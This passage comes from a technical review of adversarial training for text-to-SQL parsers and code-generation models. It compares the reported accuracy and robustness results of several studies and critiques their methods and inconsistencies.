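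A semantic parser may face a trade-off between robustness and accuracy if it is too simple to handle both the original and the reworded questions. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) cites earlier work in which adversarial vulnerability came from using too limited a class of models and disappeared with a richer class.

Limited training data can also cause a trade-off. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, constructed a problem where the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. The training problem is convex, so the drop in accuracy does not come from an optimiser stuck on a poor solution. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) showed that this can happen even in linear regression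 without noise, when every perturbed example has the correct label.

For example, suppose the correct output for an input $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ is $x_1 + x_3$, and a linear model learns the smallest weights that fit its data. From the input $(1, 0, 0)$, with output 1, it learns the weights $(1, 0, 0)$. If the perturbed input $(2, 1, -1)$, whose correct output is also 1, is added to the data, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$. The weight on $x_3$ is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the weight on $x_2$ has moved away from its correct value of 0. If $x_2$ varies much more than $x_3$ in ordinary inputs, the model's average error grows.

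More data, even without labels, can solve this problem by showing the model what ordinary inputs look like. In robust self-training, a model trained on the labelled data labels the new inputs, and adversarial training then uses both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this mostly eliminated the trade-off in their constructed problem, and they cite other researchers' results showing that it also reduced the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark. For a text-to-SQL model, the unlabelled inputs could be user questions without reference queries.

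Adding data to adversarial training is less reliable. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) describes cases in which it lowers standard accuracy and widens the gap between robust and standard models. Researchers also disagree about whether the trade-off is inherent or caused by current training methods, according to *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

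### Shifted word vectors and reworded questions

Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of adversarial training on the small parsers Seq2Seq, Coarse2Fine and TranX. The gradient-based kind changes word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. If $e$ is the embedding of a question and $L$ is the parser's loss on the correct logical form, the fast gradient method trains the parser on

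$$e' = e + \epsilon \frac{\nabla_e L}{\lVert \nabla_e L \rVert},$$

which moves the embedding a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent, a stronger version, takes several such steps.

The other kind adds reworded questions to the training set. The researchers chose 20% of the original questions at random and reworded them using the same six methods as in their tests, including back-translation and word substitution. Nobody checked whether the new questions kept the original meaning.

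For Coarse2Fine, the reworded questions improved every robustness measure on all three benchmarks, while the gradient methods hardly helped except on perturbed JOBS questions. The gradient methods may have helped little because a shifted embedding usually matches no actual word, and a small shift does not resemble a reordered sentence. Adding pairs of existing questions joined together did not significantly improve accuracy or robustness, so the benefit of the reworded questions seems to have come from the rewording and not just from the larger training set.

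Huang and colleagues conclude that reworded training questions at least do not harm standard accuracy, because statistical tests found no significant improvement. But the lack of a significant improvement does not rule out a loss. Their results on the original ATIS questions show some large changes:

| Training | Seq2Seq | Coarse2Fine | TranX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 73.9% | 86.2% | 79.9% |
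| Fast gradient method | 81.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 80.0% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| Function words inserted | 67.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| Function words replaced | 76.5% | 78.1% | 85.7% |
| Function words deleted | 76.9% | 85.6% | 78.5% |
| Content words replaced | 76.1% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Back-translation | 76.2% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Reordering | 75.7% | 84.8% | 77.7% |

The paper also reports a score of 80.2% for Coarse2Fine trained with all six kinds of rewording, six points lower than with ordinary training. That figure is exactly the average of the scores for the six kinds separately, so it probably does not describe a parser trained on all six together. Most of the drop comes from training with replaced content words, after which Coarse2Fine answered more than 100 fewer of the 448 test questions correctly.

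Some replacements may have changed a question's meaning and made its label wrong, since crowd workers rejected 17% of such questions in the test data. But TranX gained almost six points from the same kind of training, so wrong labels cannot fully explain the loss. A bad training run could also have produced a score as low as 62.6%. Measuring how much of the loss came from the added questions would require repeated runs.

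### Training on synonyms

Gan and colleagues tested several defences on RAT-SQL with BERT, the most accurate parser in their synonym study. They trained it on hand-picked synonyms from Spider-Syn, or on synonyms that a search-based attack proposed as training went on. They compared this training with supplying alternative names for tables and columns, which needs no retraining. If the question contains "nation" and the list gives it as another name for `country`, the parser receives "nation" as the name. Exact-match accuracy was as follows:

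| Defence | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 48.2% |
| Training on Spider-Syn | 67.8% | 59.9% |
| Training on Spider and Spider-Syn | 68.1% | 58.0% |
| Training on synonyms from BERT | 68.7% | 58.5% |
| Training on a fixed list of similar words | 48.7% | 27.7% |
| Hand-picked alternative names | 67.4% | 62.6% |
| Automatic alternative names | 68.7% | 56.0% |

All but one of these defences raised accuracy on Spider-Syn by 8 to 14 points and lowered accuracy on the original questions by 1 to 2.3 points. That drop is about 10 to 24 questions out of 1,034, so some of it could be due to chance.

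The exception lowered accuracy by about 21 points on both sets. It used the attack that turned "courses" into "trajectory" by choosing a word without considering the rest of the sentence. Gan and colleagues suggest that such training examples contradicted each other, because the column most similar to the new word was right in some and wrong in others. For "trajectory", BERT's most similar schema item was "grade conversion".

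To get better synonyms from BERT, the researchers gave it other questions from the same subject area, so that it would read "head" as the head of a department rather than a body part. They also allowed changes only to words for tables, columns and stored values. The same parser then lost one point on Spider instead of 21, so the quality of the perturbed questions mattered far more than any unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness.

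### CodeFort and the problem of learning to write typos

A code generator learns by predicting each token of a program from the tokens before it. If perturbed programs in the training data contain typos or dead code, ordinary training teaches the model to produce them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, avoided this by leaving the unnatural tokens out of the training loss. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $U$ is the set of tokens that the perturbation inserted, the loss is

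$$L = -\sum_{i \notin U} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The typo or dead code stays in the context the model uses to predict later tokens, but it is left out of the loss so that the model isn't trained to produce it. Renamed variables remain in the loss because the model should use the new name. If a loop variable in the prompt is renamed from `i` to `b`, the rest of the function has to refer to `b`.

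The full method also pairs each original program with its perturbed version and penalises the model when its predictions for their shared tokens differ. Another penalty, applied with some names hidden from the model, makes it depend less on particular names.

The researchers fine-tuned three Python CodeGen models on public code and tested them on *ReCode*, with ten versions of each kind of change. One group of models trained only on unaltered code. Another trained on data in which 25% of the programs were perturbed, without any of the special techniques. The table gives averages over the four categories of change:

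| Model and training | Standard accuracy | Robust Pass | Robust Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeGen-350M** | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 21.9% | 4.3% | 80.3% |
| Unaltered code | 23.7% | 7.5% | 68.2% |
| 25% perturbed | 24.1% | 10.6% | 55.9% |
| Full method | 24.7% | 12.5% | 49.3% |
| **CodeGen-2B** | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 38.1% | 11.7% | 69.2% |
| Unaltered code | 39.6% | 16.7% | 57.9% |
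| 25% perturbed | 38.8% | 22.9% | 41.0% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 23.2% | 39.6% |
| **CodeGen-6B** | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 44.3% | 13.7% | 69.1% |
| Unaltered code | 47.3% | 20.2% | 57.3% |
| 25% perturbed | 45.3% | 28.1% | 38.1% |
| Full method | 45.5% | 29.6% | 35.1% |

For the 6B model, training on unaltered code alone accounted for about 40% of the improvement in Robust Pass. Adding perturbed programs accounted for most of the rest, and the special techniques added only 1.5 points.

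Compared with fine-tuning on unaltered code, the full method lowered standard accuracy by 1.7 points for the 6B model and 1.3 for the 2B model, but raised it by a point for the 350M model. If limited capacity caused the trade-off, we would expect the smallest model to lose the most. These differences are small, but they do not support that explanation.

The largest gain was on syntax changes. The 6B model's Robust Pass on these was 2.2% before fine-tuning, 2.6% after training on unaltered code, and almost 28% after training on perturbed code. Dead code had caused nearly all the syntax failures in *ReCode*, so the models had probably learned to continue past it. But the training used the same transformations as the test, so the models may have learned to recognise the forms of dead code that *ReCode* inserts, such as a loop over `range(0)`, and not dead code in general.

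### Fine-tuning on perturbed instructions

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of perturbed data from that of fine-tuning in more detail. They used models from 2022 and 2023 with one to seven billion parameters. The training set had 30,087 programming instructions with answers, a little over half of them in Python. Perturbations to the instructions included typos, random capitals, synonyms, back-translation and changes of tense.

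Fine-tuning on clean instructions raised average pass@1 on perturbed HumanEval prompts from 6.2% to 26.3%, nearly as much as fine-tuning on perturbed instructions, which raised it to 26.8%. Before fine-tuning, the models had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, which may be one reason altered prompts disrupted them so badly.

Relative Degradation, the share of pass@1 that a model loses under perturbation, fell from 78.2% to 12.8% with clean instructions and to 8.2% with perturbed ones. The further fall to 8.2% looks like a useful gain, but part of it comes from lower scores on the original prompts:

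| Model | Original prompts, clean training | Original prompts, perturbed training | Perturbed prompts, clean training | Perturbed prompts, perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 21.3% | 20.2% | 17.9% | 17.7% |
| StarCoder-3B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| CodeGen-2B | 13.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| Code Llama 7B, 32-bit | 35.4% | 33.0% | 25.4% | 29.3% |
| Code Llama 7B, 16-bit | 37.9% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
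| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 51.5% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 42.4% |
| Average | 30.9% | 29.9% | 26.3% | 26.8% |

Perturbed training lowered accuracy on the original prompts by an average of one point and raised it on the perturbed ones by half a point. StarCoder-1B's Relative Degradation fell from 16.0% to 12.4%, but the model solved slightly fewer perturbed tasks than it did after clean training. Only Code Llama, which was tested at two levels of numerical precision, gained more than a point on perturbed prompts. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model, did worse on both kinds of prompt after perturbed training.

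Some of the perturbed prompts may also be faulty. In one published example, the original task is to check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. The perturbed version reads "Check that in the given list of numbers, any two numbers are closer together", which could mean that every pair must be close, although the worked examples in the prompt help to settle the meaning.

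Liu and colleagues also varied the share of perturbed training examples from 0% to 100%. They recommend 50% to 70%, where standard accuracy fell by less than 5% and Relative Degradation fell by up to 20 points. The largest reduction was for Code Llama at 70%. But the results did not change steadily with the share, and they depended on which perturbed examples were randomly sampled. They also write in one place that robustness improves further at 90% or more, and in another that it levels off above 70%, so the best share is uncertain.

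The experiment on dataset size kept the share at 60%. Doubling the training set lowered Relative Degradation by 25–35% for four of the six model configurations, with little change in standard accuracy. These must be relative reductions, since most models were losing less than 16% of their score before the increase. For example, a 30% cut would reduce a loss of 12% to about 8%. Tripling the data brought little further benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy, while quarter- and half-sized sets lowered both accuracy and robustness. Larger sets also meant more training steps, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of more varied examples from that of longer training.

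### Perturbed and varied examples in the prompt

A user who cannot retrain a model can still change the examples in its prompt. Zhuo and colleagues gave Codex ten ordinary examples on GeoQuery and five on Scholar, then added perturbed versions of those examples. For comparison, they doubled the number of ordinary examples.

| Prompt | GeoQuery standard accuracy | GeoQuery robust accuracy | Scholar standard accuracy | Scholar robust accuracy |
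|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.4% | 77.3% | 23.1% | 53.1% |
| With typo versions added | 73.6% | 77.3% | 35.0% | 52.8% |
| With rewritten versions added | 75.5% | 78.5% | 35.9% | 56.6% |
| Twice as many ordinary examples | 79.7% | 78.7% | 40.3% | 56.0% |

Of the seven kinds of perturbed examples, rewritten ones helped most, but they raised robust accuracy by only 1.2 points on GeoQuery and 3.5 on Scholar. Doubling the number of ordinary examples gave about the same robust accuracy and higher standard accuracy. If a prompt has room for ten more examples, new questions are therefore a better choice than altered copies of the old ones.

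The choice of ordinary examples seemed to matter more. Zhuo and colleagues compared random selection with several other ways of choosing 50 examples for GeoQuery. The best method grouped questions with similar words, giving rarer words more weight, and took one question from each group. By the paper's description, the worst method chose the questions with the lowest perplexity, meaning those most predictable to GPT-2.

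| Selection | Standard accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied wording | 85.64% | 77.74% | 85.10% |
| Random | 74.18% | 66.58% | 73.22% |
| Low perplexity | 70.76% | 45.71% | 50.82% |

With varied examples, both standard and robust accuracy were more than 11 points higher than with one random selection of 50 examples. The advantage was only one or two points over another random selection of 50 in the same paper, which had 84.62% standard accuracy and 83.22% robust accuracy. Because the two random selections differ by ten points, it is hard to attribute a similar difference to the selection method.

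The two random runs also have exactly the same average perturbed accuracy, 66.58%, which is suspicious because their other scores differ so much. In the run with the higher scores, perturbed accuracy is too low to be consistent with the other two numbers. In the other run, Codex would have had to correct nearly half of its wrong answers when the questions changed, which is implausible. The figures for random selection are therefore a poor baseline.

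The low-perplexity result is harder to dismiss. Prompts with low-perplexity examples scored only 3.4 points below the lower-scoring random run in standard accuracy, but 22.4 points below it in robust accuracy. These examples also had the least varied vocabulary on GeoQuery, so a prompt with repetitive wording may work fairly well on questions phrased in the usual way but badly on others.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that more varied wording in the examples improves robustness. But varied questions probably also come with more varied SQL queries, which could help Codex regardless of the wording. Changing only the phrasing of the examples while keeping the queries fixed would separate the two effects, and repeating the test with many random selections would show how much of the result is due to chance.

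### Perturbations not seen in training

A defence is more valuable if it also works on changes that its designers did not anticipate. Gan and colleagues tested their defences on questions from two search-based attacks, with these results:

| Defence | Attack with similar-word list | Attack with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 48.8% |
| Training on Spider-Syn | 49.6% | 54.9% |
| Training on synonyms from BERT | 55.7% | 59.2% |
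| Hand-picked alternative names | 34.2% | 44.5% |
| Automatic alternative names | 61.2% | 52.5% |

Training on BERT's synonyms raised accuracy by almost 18 points on the similar-word attack, although the parser had not trained on that attack. Training on Spider-Syn also helped against both attacks. The hand-picked names were the best defence on Spider-Syn, where they matched the test synonyms, but they lowered the parser's accuracy under both attacks. The automatic names did best against the similar-word attack because they came from the same source as the attack's words.

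These results show some transfer from one set of synonyms to another, but they do not show transfer to other kinds of change or to an attacker who responds to the defence. The researchers searched for harmful questions only against the undefended parser, then gave the same questions to the defended parsers. A new search against each defended parser would probably find more failures.

Training a model to handle one kind of change can also make it worse at handling another. In *EvoSchema*, including irrelevant tables in the training prompts helped Code Llama with added tables but made it worse at choosing the right tables after a table was split. Training on a wide range of altered schemas improved its choices on split tables too. These schemas included split tables, so the result does not show how the model would handle a kind of change missing from its training.

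Liu and colleagues provide a more direct test with StarCoder-1B. They trained separate versions on changes to characters, words or sentences and tested these versions on every kind:

| Fine-tuning data | Original prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean instructions | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character changes | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
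| Word changes | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentence changes | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

This table shows little sign of transfer. Training on sentence changes helped slightly with character changes, but in most other cases a model trained on one kind of change did worse on the others than the model trained on clean instructions. Training on word changes lowered accuracy even on word changes. Relative Degradation on that test still improved, from 13.6% to 3.5%, because accuracy on the original prompts dropped by more than four points.

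Robustness seems to transfer somewhat better between similar changes. After clean training, StarCoder-1B solved 14.8% of problems with random capitals in the prompt. Training on typos raised this to 16.0%, and training on swapped letters raised it to 16.3%, the same score as training on random capitals. But each gain is only about two of the 161 HumanEval problems. Clean training also gave the best results on prompts with typos and on prompts with swapped letters.
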